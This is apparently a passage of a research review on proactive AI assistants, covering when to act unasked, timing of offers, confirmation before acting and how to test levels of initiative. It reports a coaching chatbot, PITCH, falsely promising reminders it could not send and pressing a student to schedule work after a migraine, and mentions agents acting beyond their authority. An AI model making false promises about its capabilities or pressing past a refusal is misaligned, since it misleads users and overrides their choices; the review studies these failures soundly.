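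This seems to conflict with Horvitz's rule, under which the same probabilities and utilities lead to the same choice. But a probability based on other people is more likely to be wrong for this person, and the assistant will learn more by asking. An and colleagues add that some people have no stable preference, in which case the assistant should stop asking and choose something easy to reverse, unless the consequences are serious. Their paper describes a vision for such an assistant but does not test one.

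Tang and colleagues treat permission as a fixed limit, separate from the expected-utility calculation. Without that limit, a high enough probability or a large enough benefit could justify any action, including one the user never authorised. If Martin has not allowed the assistant to accept invitations, it may not accept one even at p = 0.999, though it may ask him for permission. Tang and colleagues also rule out any action with too high a chance of severe harm, however good its average result.

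### Horvitz's principles and the CALO criteria

The calculation is part of a longer set of design advice. Horvitz lists 12 principles, which Mutlu groups under four questions:

- *Is it worth acting?* Automation should offer real value beyond what users can do directly, and the system should weigh costs, benefits and uncertainty before acting.
- *Does the system know enough?* It should take account of its uncertainty about the user's goals, ask about important doubts, and offer something less precise when it is less sure.
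- *Is the timing right?* It should consider what the user is attending to, keep the cost of bad guesses low, and behave with ordinary courtesy.
- *Can the user stay in control?* Users should be able to start and stop the service easily and refine its results. The system should remember recent exchanges and keep learning from what users do.

Several of these principles change the utilities used in the calculation. If Martin can remove an unwanted entry with one click, a wrong action does less harm, and the assistant can reasonably act at a lower probability that he wants the entry. Improving the undo button may therefore help automation as much as improving the classifier.

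*The Design of a Proactive Personal Agent for Task Management* (Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues, 2012) describes the design of this part of CALO and sets out what users should be able to expect of proactive help. The criteria include the guidelines that Kraus and colleagues adopted: help should be valuable, competent, controllable, transparent, unobtrusive and safe. It should also be *pertinent* to the current situation, *deferent*, meaning it does not impose itself, and *anticipatory* of future as well as present needs.

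A separate layer of the agent looked for helpful actions and decided when they were appropriate. It relied on "assistance patterns", in which the designers had worked out much of the reasoning in advance.

Some of the criteria, such as value, obtrusiveness and safety, fit easily into a utility calculation as benefits or drawbacks. Control and transparency fit less well, because an assistant could score highly by making good decisions that Martin can neither understand nor overrule. A designer who cares about control and transparency should therefore make them requirements rather than give them points.

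### Learning how much initiative people want

Few users will fill in a table of utilities, so recent research tries to learn their preferences from behaviour. Models left to their own judgement vary widely. *HALO* (2026) compared the proactive choices of ten models with human judgements of what was acceptable. In one group of scenarios, Gemini3.8-Flash held back 39% of the time and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.5%. Across the ten models, about 55% of responses were acceptable.

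A new assistant has no information about its user, and its early mistakes may persuade them to switch it off. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training an assistant on simulated people. The researchers took 1,000 fictional adults from a dataset based on US census statistics, and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote a week of activities for each one. At moments when help might be useful, the assistant made a proposal, and the simulated person judged whether it was appropriate and explained why.

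This produced about 100,000 training examples, labelled with five kinds of preference: when to interrupt, which areas of life matter most, how much control to keep, how the assistant should talk, and how it should adapt to different places and activities. "Always ask before purchases over $50" is a preference about control.

A small language model that can run on a phone first learned patterns shared by the whole simulated population. The assistant then adapted to one person by slightly adjusting the model's internal activity after feedback, without retraining it. For example, if someone repeatedly rejected offers because they wanted more control, the adjustment for that preference became stronger.

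The researchers measured how often the assistant's decision to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's judgement. The rate was 14% for the untrained model. Training it only to imitate good responses raised the rate to 39%, and also training it on the five kinds of preference raised it to 82%. Adapting to individuals brought the average to about 88%, but the improvement over the first stage was not statistically significant for activities absent from the training data.

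These figures depend heavily on which model simulates the user. The assistant scored 88% with users simulated by GPT-4.1, which had also helped create the training data. It scored 55% when Claude Sonnet 4 simulated the users and 40% when Llama-3.1-70B did. Most of the improvement from adding simulated people came between 10 and 100 personas, and going from 100 to 1,000 brought no overall gain.

Xuan and colleagues also tested the assistant with 34 real people. Each saw ten everyday situations with two possible responses, and chose the personalised one 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Participants often cared about timing and whether the assistant asked first, but differed in what they wanted. In a second test, people whose assistant adapted over ten interactions rated it higher on average for trust, comfort and satisfaction than people whose assistant stayed the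 same. The groups were too small to show how large the difference is, and participants judged illustrated scenarios rather than interruptions to their own day.

Another weakness of learning from feedback is that the feedback is incomplete. Xuan and colleagues' assistant treats an ignored offer as a sign that the user disliked it, though they acknowledge that the user may have been busy. Tang and colleagues point out that when an assistant stays silent, it doesn't learn whether help would have been welcome. If Martin ignores three drafts during a hectic week, the assistant may stop offering them and then get no evidence that it was wrong to stop.

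LookOut reduced this problem by also recording what users did unprompted. If someone opened the calendar soon after reading an email, LookOut saved that email as an example of a message that called for scheduling, even if the program had not offered to help.

An assistant that learns from feedback is also harder to adjust deliberately than one that keeps probabilities and utilities separate. In Derner's method, the operator can change the loss for an unsafe action without retraining anything. If Martin moves to a job where a mistaken acceptance could lose a client, he could change one number in a calculation like Horvitz's. An assistant that has learned his old preferences may have to get several invitations wrong before it becomes more careful.

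## Choosing when and how to offer help

A threshold for acting determines whether an offer of help is worth making, but not when or how to make it. Suppose Martin's assistant has drafted a calendar entry for Ruth's meeting while he is writing an email. It can interrupt him to show him the draft, or wait until he has sent the email. It can show one line or a paragraph, in a corner of the screen or on top of his work. Studies of real and simulated assistants suggest that such details can determine whether people want the help.

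### Show people good help before asking if they want it

*Be Quiet?* (Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko, 2003) examined whether people dislike all unrequested advice or only bad advice. Forty-nine students used an unfamiliar text editor with no menus and no mouse, so every command needed a key combination. After a training video, each student made 25 marked changes to a document. One group could look up commands in a paper manual. A second group could ask an animated face on the screen, which answered aloud. A third group had the same assistant, but it also volunteered tips.

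A researcher in the next room secretly chose everything the assistant said, so the experiment could test good advice without needing a program that could give it. The researcher followed strict rules, giving a tip only if a student was doing something the slow way, such as moving through a sentence one character at a time, or if the next step was obvious, such as pasting after copying. The researcher never suggested a command that the student had already used or asked about, and suggested each command at most once.

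The tips made no clear difference to performance. Students took about 14.5 minutes with either assistant and 13.4 with the manual, but that gap could be due to chance. All three groups remembered about the same number of commands. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

Opinions differed much more. Of the 15 students who received tips, 12 liked them, and the group strongly agreed that the tips came at the right time. But only four of the 18 students whose assistant just answered questions said they would have welcomed tips. Everyone who used an assistant knew Microsoft's Clippit and had a poor opinion of it, and Xiao and colleagues suspect this influenced those answers. When people are asked whether they want proactive help, their answers may mostly reflect the last bad assistant they used, so it is better to let them try a good one before asking.

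Xiao and colleagues conclude that an assistant should make a suggestion only when it is extremely confident that the advice will be worthwhile. Such caution has a drawback, as one student complained: "When I really needed help, it didn't say anything." But they also mention a study by Mackay in which people learned an editor's commands equally well whether or not the suggested commands were relevant to what they were doing. Mackay advised letting users switch tips on and off rather than trying to perfect the rules for giving them. The two conclusions are compatible, because irrelevant tips might teach people something and still annoy them.

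### Make fewer offers

Language models can now give this kind of help without a hidden researcher. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a programming assistant on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for an early test reported in *Need Help?*. The assistant read the user's code and made suggestions in a chat panel, such as bug fixes and new features. Each of 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with one of three versions of this assistant and for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant that waited for questions. The table compares each version with the ordinary assistant.

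| Version | How it offered help | Increase in tests that the code passed | Users who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest | Three suggestions at a time, at least 20 seconds apart | 18% | 90% |
| Suggest and preview | The same, with a button to preview each change in the code | 12% | 80% |
| Persistent | Five suggestions at a time, after waits of only 5 seconds, with less guidance to the model on what to suggest | 12% | 47% |

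All three versions helped people get more done, but users called the persistent one distracting and annoying, which a measure of output alone would have missed. Users of the persistent version opened more suggestions per task than users of the basic version (9.5 against 6.4) but copied fewer (2.1 against 3.1), although these differences were not statistically significant. The persistent version differed in the frequency, number and quality of its suggestions, so the study can't show which of these people minded. But the extra suggestions brought no measurable gain in output, which is a good reason to start with only a few.

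The productivity figures may overstate the benefit of taking initiative because the ordinary assistant could not see the user's code. One participant called it "pretty useless" for that reason. Some of the benefit may have come from access to the code, and would have appeared even if the assistant had waited for questions.

The suggestions were also easy to ignore. Each appeared as a one-line summary that users could open for details, and none appeared while the user was typing. Of the 69 suggestions people formally accepted, 18 were ideas for new features and 18 were fixes for bugs the user had not yet run into. Only one explained existing code, and only one pointed to documentation. Five of the six rejected suggestions were to make the code more efficient or better organised, which the study's tasks did not reward. Chen and colleagues infer that people prefer suggestions they can act on.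 Martin would probably rather have a draft reply to Ruth than advice on how to answer invitations.

### Wait for a natural break

Research has found that people mind interruptions less when they aren't thinking hard or have just finished part of a task. *Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a programming assistant called Codellaborator. The assistant could offer help when the user completed a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, finished a comment, kept some code selected for 15 seconds, or did nothing for 30 seconds. If the user ignored an offer made during a pause, the assistant waited 30 seconds longer before the next one.

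Eighteen students tried three versions. They understood the assistant's responses faster when it decided when to help in this way than when it only answered requests. But it also disrupted their work, and they lost track of what it was doing, since it could edit their code as well as send messages. The full version gave the assistant a visible cursor, a label such as "Writing code...", and conversations attached to particular lines. Students found this version less disruptive and were more aware of the assistant's actions. Pu and colleagues added these features together, so it isn't clear which helped, but an assistant that changes someone's work should at least show where it is working. Some students also felt they understood their own code less well, and better timing may not solve that problem.

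A more recent study, *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), tested the timing of offers in ordinary work. It followed 15 professional developers for five days as they worked on their own projects in Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. An assistant offered to improve their code when they gave the AI an ambiguous instruction, when they rejected one of its edits, and after a commit, which records a finished set of changes in a project's history. The developers took up 52% of the offers made after commits and dismissed 62% of those made after they had rejected an edit.

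In interviews before the study, developers had asked for offers at points like commits. One said that writing code and optimising it were separate jobs, and the second could wait. The results support offering help at those points, but the offers also differed in content. The assistant offered to review the developer's work after a commit, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more help with something it had just got wrong, which developers might have declined at any moment. Either way, an assistant should hold an offer that isn't urgent until the user finishes something, and should not follow a refusal with another offer. Martin's assistant, for example, could keep its draft until he has sent his email.

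Kuo and colleagues also found that developers took about 45 seconds to interpret well-timed suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for responses they had requested. They think this is because the suggestions more closely matched what the developers were thinking about. Another possibility is that people ask for help with their hardest problems, and those answers take longer to read.

The studies disagree about whether a pause is a good moment to offer help. Chen and colleagues' assistant made suggestions after only five seconds without activity, and most users of the two less persistent versions were happy with it. Pu and colleagues waited 30 seconds because someone who has stopped typing may be thinking. The difference may depend on how intrusive the help is, since an assistant that starts editing someone's code disturbs their thinking far more than a line in a side panel does.

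Chen and colleagues' assistant offered help immediately when a user's program failed to run. That was probably a better time than after a rejected edit, because the user had a problem to solve, whereas a developer who rejects an edit may want the assistant to stop.

### Keep to the part of the task the user is working on

An assistant can also volunteer help within an answer. Someone valuing a company might ask ChatGPT how to choose a discount rate, and the reply might also discuss rival companies and the layout of the final report. Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied such conversations in *Precision Proactivity*. They asked 34 finance professionals to value a fictional tyre manufacturer within ten hours, using GPT-4o. The professionals' messages averaged 34 words, and the model's replies averaged 404. Other finance experts then graded the reports on 101 parts of the job.

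The study concerns *cognitive load*, the demand a task makes on working memory. *Intrinsic* load comes from the difficulty of the task itself, while *extraneous* load is avoidable effort, such as working out how a muddled or off-topic reply relates to the question. Lepine and colleagues estimated both by comparing each message's content with a detailed map of the valuation task.

The experts gave higher grades to parts of a report that used more AI-generated material, and lower grades where the conversation had involved more extraneous load. When this load was one standard deviation higher, grades were about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 5, roughly three times the drop for intrinsic load. Poor work was most strongly linked to the model switching to a part of the task that the user had not raised. After accounting for these switches, the researchers found no clear separate link between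 quality and other loosely related material in the replies.

Shorter replies are therefore only a partial remedy. Someone choosing a discount rate may find a long explanation of discount rates useful but be distracted by two sentences about the final report. Less experienced professionals did especially badly when extraneous load was high, though they also gained more from using the AI's material. Designers can't assume that the people who most need help can pick out the useful parts.

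This evidence is correlational, so the hardest parts of the valuation may have both confused the professionals and led the model to change the subject. The load figures are estimates from transcripts, since nobody measured people's effort. Lepine and colleagues recommend that an assistant answer the question at hand and list any other topics for the user to open, but they have not tested this design.

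Their findings seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose participants often accepted ideas for new features and praised suggestions they hadn't known to ask for. The way the assistants presented their ideas may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' participants could skip a one-line summary beside their code, while the finance professionals had to read through the model's digressions to find the answer they wanted. If this explanation is right, an assistant can raise unexpected ideas as long as it keeps them separate from the answer. Testing this explanation would require presenting the same ideas in both forms.

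### Let the user change the subject

An assistant that contacts people at set times has little information about what they are doing when its message arrives. *Having Lunch Now* describes PITCH, a planning coach that used GPT-4 and checked in with people every morning and evening through the workplace chat program Slack. It messaged 12 graduate students for 14 days at times they had chosen, producing 336 conversations.

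Many of these went well, and ten students took up at least one suggestion. One had no time for a five-minute mindfulness break between meetings, so PITCH suggested a few deep breaths instead. The student agreed and said that evening that it had helped. Five students also told PITCH about their progress without being asked, including one who listed the tasks she had finished and added "having lunch now".

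PITCH did worse when the plan needed to change. One morning, it was meant to get a student to set aside time for focused work. The student replied that they had a migraine. PITCH said it was sorry, then tried three more times to schedule the session before the student refused outright. One evening, when a student complained of being "tortured by the course work", PITCH asked whether she had finished tasks 5, 6 and 7, and she said she was too busy to chat.

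The researchers compared a version of PITCH that kept the same general goal with one that rotated through specific goals, such as concentrated work or mindfulness. With the rotating goals, students refused in 3.7% of their messages on average, compared with 1.2% with the general goal. But they also accepted suggestions more often, in 10.5% of messages compared with 6.6%. Specific goals can be useful if the assistant gives them up readily. The researchers suggest that the assistant should watch for resistance, ask about the person's situation before giving more advice, and change the topic if necessary.

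### Give people time to answer, and let them finish

PITCH often asked two questions in one message and replied the moment a student sent anything. One evening it asked how a student's day had gone and whether he had tackled three tasks. He wrote "Perfect", and PITCH immediately asked which task was most engaging. He then wrote that he had started all of them, which answered the first message's question about the tasks. PITCH next asked about his energy and focus, and he replied that he hoped to finish by the weekend. His three messages made sense together, but PITCH treated each as a complete answer.

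About 3% of the students' messages were late answers of this kind. An assistant can avoid the problem by asking one question at a time and waiting a little in case the person has more to say. The delay matters less for a chatbot that only answers requests, because the user decides what the conversation is about.

PITCH also replied to every message, including goodbyes. When a student said "Bye", it wished her a productive day, and when she said "Bye" again, it sent another farewell. The only way to end a conversation was to stop replying, and the researchers worry that this could teach people to ignore the assistant's messages in general. A single offer of help should be easy to ignore, but people who have learned to ignore an assistant will miss its useful messages too.

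### Promise only what the assistant can do

A student asked PITCH to remind her about a database course the next day. It said it would, although it could not send reminders or retain conversations from one day to the next. When she asked the following day what the task was, PITCH told her she had not mentioned one. Four of the 12 students had experiences of this kind. On another occasion, PITCH correctly said it couldn't send reminders, so students could not learn from experience what to expect.

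A false promise can leave someone worse off than a refusal, because a person who expects a reminder may not write a note. Developers can give the model an accurate list of its functions, but the model may still make mistakes. A safer design confirms a reminder only after the software has created it. Likewise, Martin's assistant should say "I've told Ruth" only after it has sent the message.

The PITCH study had no comparison group without a coach, so it can't show whether the conversations improved the students' days. All but one of the students were in computer science, and newer models may handle some of these situations better. But the transcripts show problems that a satisfaction score could easily miss, such as when someone has given up on being understood but still replies politely.

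### Check that the user has really finished

Waiting for a natural break works only if the assistant can recognise one. Software records a commit, but physical work often provides no such signal. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could detect when someone had completed a step. The recordings came from headsets worn by people doing tasks such as binding a notebook or making a badge. An assistant gave each instruction and waited for the person to say they were ready for the next. The models had to identify when the assistant could have continued without being told.

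This tests only timing, because the next instruction was already fixed and the models didn't have to work out what help the person needed. The table gives selected results for 1,179 steps. "Time saved" is a percentage of what perfect timing would have saved.

| How the system decided to move on | Steps with a false alarm | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| After the time an expert took | 39.6% | 35.8% |
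| After the expert's time plus ten seconds | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 checked a camera image every second | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro checked video every second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro chose when to check again | 11.0% | 31.9% |

Gemini's judgements from video were correct 83% of the time, but it would have moved on at the wrong time in almost half the steps, because it made a judgement every second and a single wrong "yes" would trigger the next instruction. Even a model that gave a wrong "yes" only 2% of the time would do so at least once in about a third of 20-second waits, assuming independent errors. Accuracy on single judgements is therefore a poor guide to how often an assistant will interrupt too soon.

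Gemini did better when it estimated how long a step would take, waited, and then looked again. This gave it fewer chances to make a mistake. Requiring two or three "yes" answers in a row can also reduce false alarms, though it may save less time.

These figures probably understate what an assistant could do now. The models are no longer the newest, and Andrist and colleagues left out slower reasoning models because a live assistant has to respond quickly. The study used only recordings, so nobody experienced the interruptions. Andrist and colleagues suggest that an assistant could stay quiet until several signs agree, such as the camera image, the time elapsed and a pause in the person's speech. It could also ask "are you ready?" instead of moving on, so that if it has misjudged the moment, the person can say no and finish binding the notebook.

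## Testing levels of initiative with users

Martin's employer could time an assistant's messages perfectly and still not know whether staff want it to notify them, suggest a reply or answer for them. It could find out directly by building versions with different levels of initiative and having people use them. The few experiments of this kind mostly favour an assistant that works out what the user needs and then asks before acting. But most were short, and mistakes did little real harm in any of them.

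### When a robot decides for people

In 2019, Peng and colleagues had 36 people try their three-level robot in a shop, where it helped customers make a choice. Kraus and colleagues report that the medium level, at which the robot checked its guess with the customer before acting, was the most helpful.

Kraus and colleagues' own experiment, published in 2021, compared four actions based on the IP continuum:

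- *None*. The robot waits until the user asks for help, then recommends an option.
- *Notification*. The robot says that it can help. The user can ignore this or accept, and hears a recommendation only after accepting.
- *Suggestion*. The robot recommends an option, gives a reason and asks the user to accept or decline.
- *Intervention*. The robot picks the option itself, says what it chose and why, and moves on to the next step.

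The 42 participants, 37 of them students, used a laptop with a small humanoid robot seated beside it to plan two home-improvement projects. They planned a wooden nesting box and a wall candle holder made of copper tubes, but did not have to build them. Each project had five steps, and each step offered four methods worth up to 30 points. For joining the parts of the nesting box, a cordless screwdriver earned all 30 points and a nail gun earned none. Each participant experienced only one of the four actions, so the groups had ten or eleven people each.

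People rated the robot that notified them more competent and more reliable than the one that intervened. They also rated it more competent than the one that waited. Suggestions did not differ significantly from any other action on either measure, so the experiment gives no good reason to prefer notifications to suggestions.

Intervention got low ratings even though the robot never chose badly. Kraus and colleagues had programmed it to pick only the best option so that incompetence wouldn't affect people's trust. People still thought it less competent when it chose for them, which suggests that they objected to more than the risk of error. An assistant that answered every invitation exactly as Martin would have might get a similar reception.

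The notification condition is harder to interpret. People who accepted the robot's offer then received a suggestion they could also decline, so they had two chances to say no. This condition also involved the longest conversation, and Kraus and colleagues think people may have liked the extra dialogue.

The results also varied between the projects. On the nesting box, which people found easier, the robot that waited got lower ratings than the one that notified. On the candle holder, the two got similar ratings, and people rated the robot that waited more reliable than the one that intervened. Kraus and colleagues suggest that asking for help is worth the effort when a task is hard. But everyone planned the nesting box first, so by the second project people may have learned how to use a robot that waits.

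Overall trust did not differ significantly between the four groups, but the level of initiative may still affect it. A comparison of two groups of this size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Kraus and colleagues' explanation is that overall trust takes longer to form than one session allows.

The researchers had also hoped to compare two ways of timing the robot's help. It spoke either at fixed steps or whenever someone had not chosen a method within twelve seconds, which they took as a sign of uncertainty. The choice buttons stayed locked for the first eight seconds, so the robot was reacting to a four-second pause. A check showed that they had failed to tie the robot's timing to people's uncertainty, and they left timing out of their analysis.

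### Anticipating more and asking first

Unlike a robot that waits, one that intervenes predicts what the user needs and acts without approval. In *Towards Proactive Interactions for In-Vehicle Conversational Assistants Utilizing Large Language Models*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2024) treated these as separate dimensions, which they called assumption and autonomy. They combined them into five levels for a car's voice assistant.

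Forty people aged 18 to 35 sat in a stationary car in front of a curved screen showing a moving scene. Each person tried all five levels in random order, with ten prepared questions per level, and a session took about an hour. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already dated. The table gives an example of each level and its average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Level | Anticipation | Example | Helpful | Natural | Appropriate | Usable |
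|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Turns on the air conditioning when told to | 3.76 | 4.17 | 4.55 | 3.74 |
| 2 | Some | The driver says they are hot; it offers to turn on the air conditioning | 4.93 | 5.07 | 4.75 | 4.67 |
| 3 | Some | The driver says they are hot; it says it will turn on the air conditioning and proposes 25°C | 5.45 | 5.74 | 5.00 | 5.14 |
| 4 | Strong | Offers, unprompted, to set the driver's usual 25°C | 5.98 | 6.19 | 5.92 | 5.62 |
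| 5 | Strong | Sets the usual 25°C unprompted and says so; the driver can stop it | 5.47 | 4.28 | 4.88 | 4.94 |

Level 4, which combines strong anticipation with the user's approval, had the highest average on every measure of quality. Designers might conclude from these experiments that an assistant should anticipate much but let the user confirm, and this result is the best evidence for that rule.

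Two of three comparisons between levels fit the rule. Levels 2 and 4 both ask first, and people preferred the one that anticipated more. Levels 4 and 5 anticipate equally, and people preferred level 4, which asks first. But levels 2 and 3 also anticipate equally, and level 3, which goes ahead without asking, scored higher on all four measures in the table.

This may be because the driver at level 3 has just complained about the heat, so an offer to turn on the air conditioning only delays it, and the assistant still checks the temperature. At levels 4 and 5 the assistant raises the matter itself, before the driver has given any sign of wanting anything. If this is right, confirmation matters most when the assistant has taken the initiative. When Martin says he must find a room for Thursday, he may not want the assistant to ask whether it should look for one. Du and colleagues did not test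 this explanation, and their levels differed in several ways at once.

The comparison of levels 4 and 5 is less clear than the averages suggest. People rated level 5 as only slightly more autonomous than level 4 (6.47 against 6.32), and the difference was not statistically significant. Yet they rated it almost two points lower for naturalness. Something about level 5 put people off, but it may not have been a perception of greater autonomy.

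The model also didn't always behave at the intended level. In a separate check of its conversations, experts judged that about 18% of those meant for level 5 were at level 4, and about 10% of those meant for level 4 were at level 5. This mixing would tend to make the two levels look more alike than they are.

The experiment may also have made confirmation look easier than it would be on a motorway, because the car was parked and participants could answer questions without diverting attention from driving. Drivers may also want different levels of initiative for different functions. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), which surveyed 126 people about functions in cars, identifies safety risk, improved safety and privacy among the characteristics that influence how much autonomy people prefer. For example, someone may be happy to let the car set the temperature but not share their location.

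### When confirmation made little difference

A much larger experiment, *Balancing automation and control* (Hennekeuser, Vaziri and colleagues, 2026), found hardly any effect. It tested a German-language chat assistant that files business trip requests. Participants, all employed adults, played an employee requesting a trip from Hamburg to Munich. One version of the assistant filed the request as soon as it had the details, while the other showed the details and waited for approval.

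The analysis covered 462 people, split about evenly between the two versions. They rated the assistant for trust, transparency, ease of use, usefulness and their own autonomy. None of the five ratings differed significantly between the versions on its own, but a test that combined all five found a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). Filing method, age and gender together explained about 3.5% of the variation in people's answers.

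With groups this large, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of about a third of a standard deviation on any one rating, so asking for confirmation likely had little effect on what people thought of this assistant.

This result may be consistent with the car study. Du and colleagues' participants tried five versions in an hour, which makes differences easy to notice. Hennekeuser and colleagues' participants saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. Martin's colleagues would be in a similar position if their employer gave them a single assistant.

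The tasks also differed in who took the initiative. Anna Schneider wanted the request filed, and the automatic version filed it, whereas Kraus and colleagues' robot took over a choice that the user was still making. The business-trip experiment tested autonomy on a requested task, so it can't show how people would react to an assistant that noticed a meeting in Munich and booked the trip unasked.

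A mistake would also have mattered little to the participants, who were making an imaginary trip for a payment of two euros. People might value a confirmation step more if the assistant were about to spend their own money. The assistant ran on a small model with about seven billion parameters, partly because computing power was limited.

### Whether confirming improves the result

Ratings can't show how well people use their chance to confirm. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured this more directly. The study gave 248 people six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. They worked with an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, which first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each action, do both, or do neither.

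The table shows how often the final result was correct in three of the tasks and on average across all six.

| The user could intervene in | Currency exchange | Weekday alarms | Trip to Japan | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0% | 95% | 6% | 54% |
| Carrying out the plan | 0% | 89% | 23% | 53% |
| Planning | 10% | 75% | 3% | 47% |
| Both stages | 13% | 82% | 22% | 56% |

The effects differed by task. The agent's plan for the currency exchange put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them unless the user split the step, which few did. The alarm plan was already correct, and some users made it worse by editing it. The plan for Japan was also sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Users who could check each action sometimes caught this. On average, the four groups did not differ significantly.

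Reviewing the plan did not help people judge whether to trust it. In the three tasks that began with flawed plans, at most 27% of any group judged this correctly. Most people seem to have trusted the plans because they looked plausible. Those who took part in both stages also reported a heavier mental load. He and colleagues conclude that designers should adjust the user's involvement to the task and the person rather than set it in advance.

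Better displays may not solve this problem. Across the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the steps of an agent that operates a computer, and they missed small errors with serious effects. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster. It also made them more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate, so measuring only speed and confidence would have been misleading.

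The number of times people approve or correct an agent is also a poor measure. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people adjusted how much they checked to suit the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some kept prompting the agent and approving its actions but checked only whether the final result worked.

Confirmation can still save work if it comes early enough. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) compared checking an agent's work only at the end with checking it at chosen points along the way. The method picks the points that should minimise total time, based on the chance that each step is right and the time needed to confirm the work, find an error and redo the steps after it.

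Forty-eight people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Checks along the way cut the average task time from 265 seconds to 229, or about 14%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred having them. With these checks, people finished about 29% sooner when the agent made an error early, only 2% sooner when the error came in the middle, and slightly later when it came near the end.

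These savings may be smaller with a more accurate agent. Six of each person's seven trials contained an error, whereas the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed for their agents implies errors in about two-thirds of runs. An agent that got each step right 99% of the time would complete nearly nine in ten twelve-step tasks without error, so most checks would only take up time.

### How well the evidence supports the rule

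"Anticipate much, but let the user confirm" has fair support as a description of what people like when they first meet an assistant. Peng and colleagues' medium level and Du and colleagues' level 4 both follow it. Kraus and colleagues' results also support the idea that people dislike having a decision taken from them, but they don't support offering a finished proposal straight away. Their best-rated robot first asked whether its help was wanted.

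The evidence that the rule helps people get tasks done correctly is much weaker. Asking users for approval protects them only if they can recognise a bad proposal. Kraus and colleagues' experiment included no bad proposals, so someone who accepted everything without thinking would have scored full points. A study by He and colleagues did include bad proposals, and people accepted many of them.

Newer models could change the balance in either direction. Du and He both used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far behind current models. Current models should be better at predicting what a user wants, which makes strong anticipation more useful and leaves fewer errors for the user to catch. But people may check less carefully if they rarely find anything wrong, and a capable model's mistakes may be harder to spot.

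The rule is a sensible starting point for Martin's assistant whenever it raises something he hasn't mentioned. His employer would still need a different kind of test to learn whether asking him prevents enough mistakes to justify the interruptions.

### Versions to compare

A better test would vary separately whether the assistant starts the task and whether it asks before acting. Ruth's invitation would then have four versions. In two, the assistant waits until Martin mentions the meeting, and in the other two it responds as soon as her email arrives. In each pair, one version drafts the reply for his approval and the other sends it and tells him. The wording, the timing of messages and the way to undo an action should be the same wherever possible, so that any difference in the results comes from the level of initiative.

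*Foundations of Proactive Agents* describes a way to measure how much the level of initiative matters to people. Participants first compare two agents that offer identical help, but one suggests it and the other carries it out. They then choose between an agent that offers complete help at the wrong level and one that misses a few details but works at the level they prefer. A participant who prefers suggestions and picks the second agent is willing to do some of the work to keep control of the decision.

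Tests should also vary the assistant's accuracy and the stakes independently. The experiment by He and colleagues couldn't separate their effects, because all three high-risk tasks began with flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks with sound ones. Martin's employer could test a less accurate and a more accurate assistant, each on both private calendar entries and messages to clients. This would show, for example, whether people check client messages carefully even when the assistant is nearly always right.

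To avoid real damage, the software could hold every message to a client for a few minutes while a colleague outside the test reviews it. The participants would have to believe the messages were going out, or the stakes would again be imaginary. They should therefore agree beforehand that some details of the test will stay hidden until the end.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) examined whether people's complaints about an agent concerned errors in its work or actions that exceeded its authority. In the study, 20 students used an agent that could send emails, write files and run commands, on tasks that differed in privacy, stakes and how easily they could be reversed. The same distinction is worth checking whenever a user is unhappy with the result, since Martin might object to a perfectly worded acceptance because he hadn't authorized the agent to accept, and better wording wouldn't fix that.

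### Results, missed errors and time

Besides users' preferences, a test should measure how often the outcome is right, how many of the assistant's errors people miss, and how long they spend supervising it. Zhou and colleagues timed confirmation and diagnosis separately from the agent's own work, and found that the two together took 22% of the total time. An office test should also count the time people spend checking without being asked, such as when Martin opens his calendar to see what the assistant has done.

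An invented example shows why a designer needs all of these numbers. Suppose the assistant handles 200 emails for Martin in four weeks and gets ten wrong. If it asks first, he spends 15 seconds on each proposal, or 50 minutes in total, and catches six of the ten errors. If it acts alone, all ten take effect. Asking therefore saves time only if those six errors would have taken more than about eight minutes each, on average, to fix.

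Deleting a calendar entry takes a few seconds, so the assistant should add entries without asking unless Martin dislikes this for other reasons. Placating a client could take an hour, so the assistant should ask before acting when a mistake could upset one. If he caught only three errors in ten, the break-even point would rise to about 17 minutes. Testers could not learn this from his preference or the assistant's accuracy without also counting the errors he missed.

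Counting missed errors requires a fairly large test, because a good assistant makes few errors. Suppose people miss half of the errors with one version and 30% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the test needs about 90 errors per version. If each person reviews 200 emails, that takes nine people per version for an assistant that is right 95% of the time, and 45 for one that is right 99% of the time. Both figures are minimums, because some people are more careful than others, so ten errors from one person provide less information than ten from different people.

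Planting extra errors would shorten the test, but people who keep finding mistakes will start to look for them. The test would then measure how well they supervise an unreliable assistant.

The test should also record when people reject good help or make it worse, as some did when they edited the correct alarm plan. Otherwise, a version that made people suspicious of everything would seem to work very well, because they would miss very few errors.

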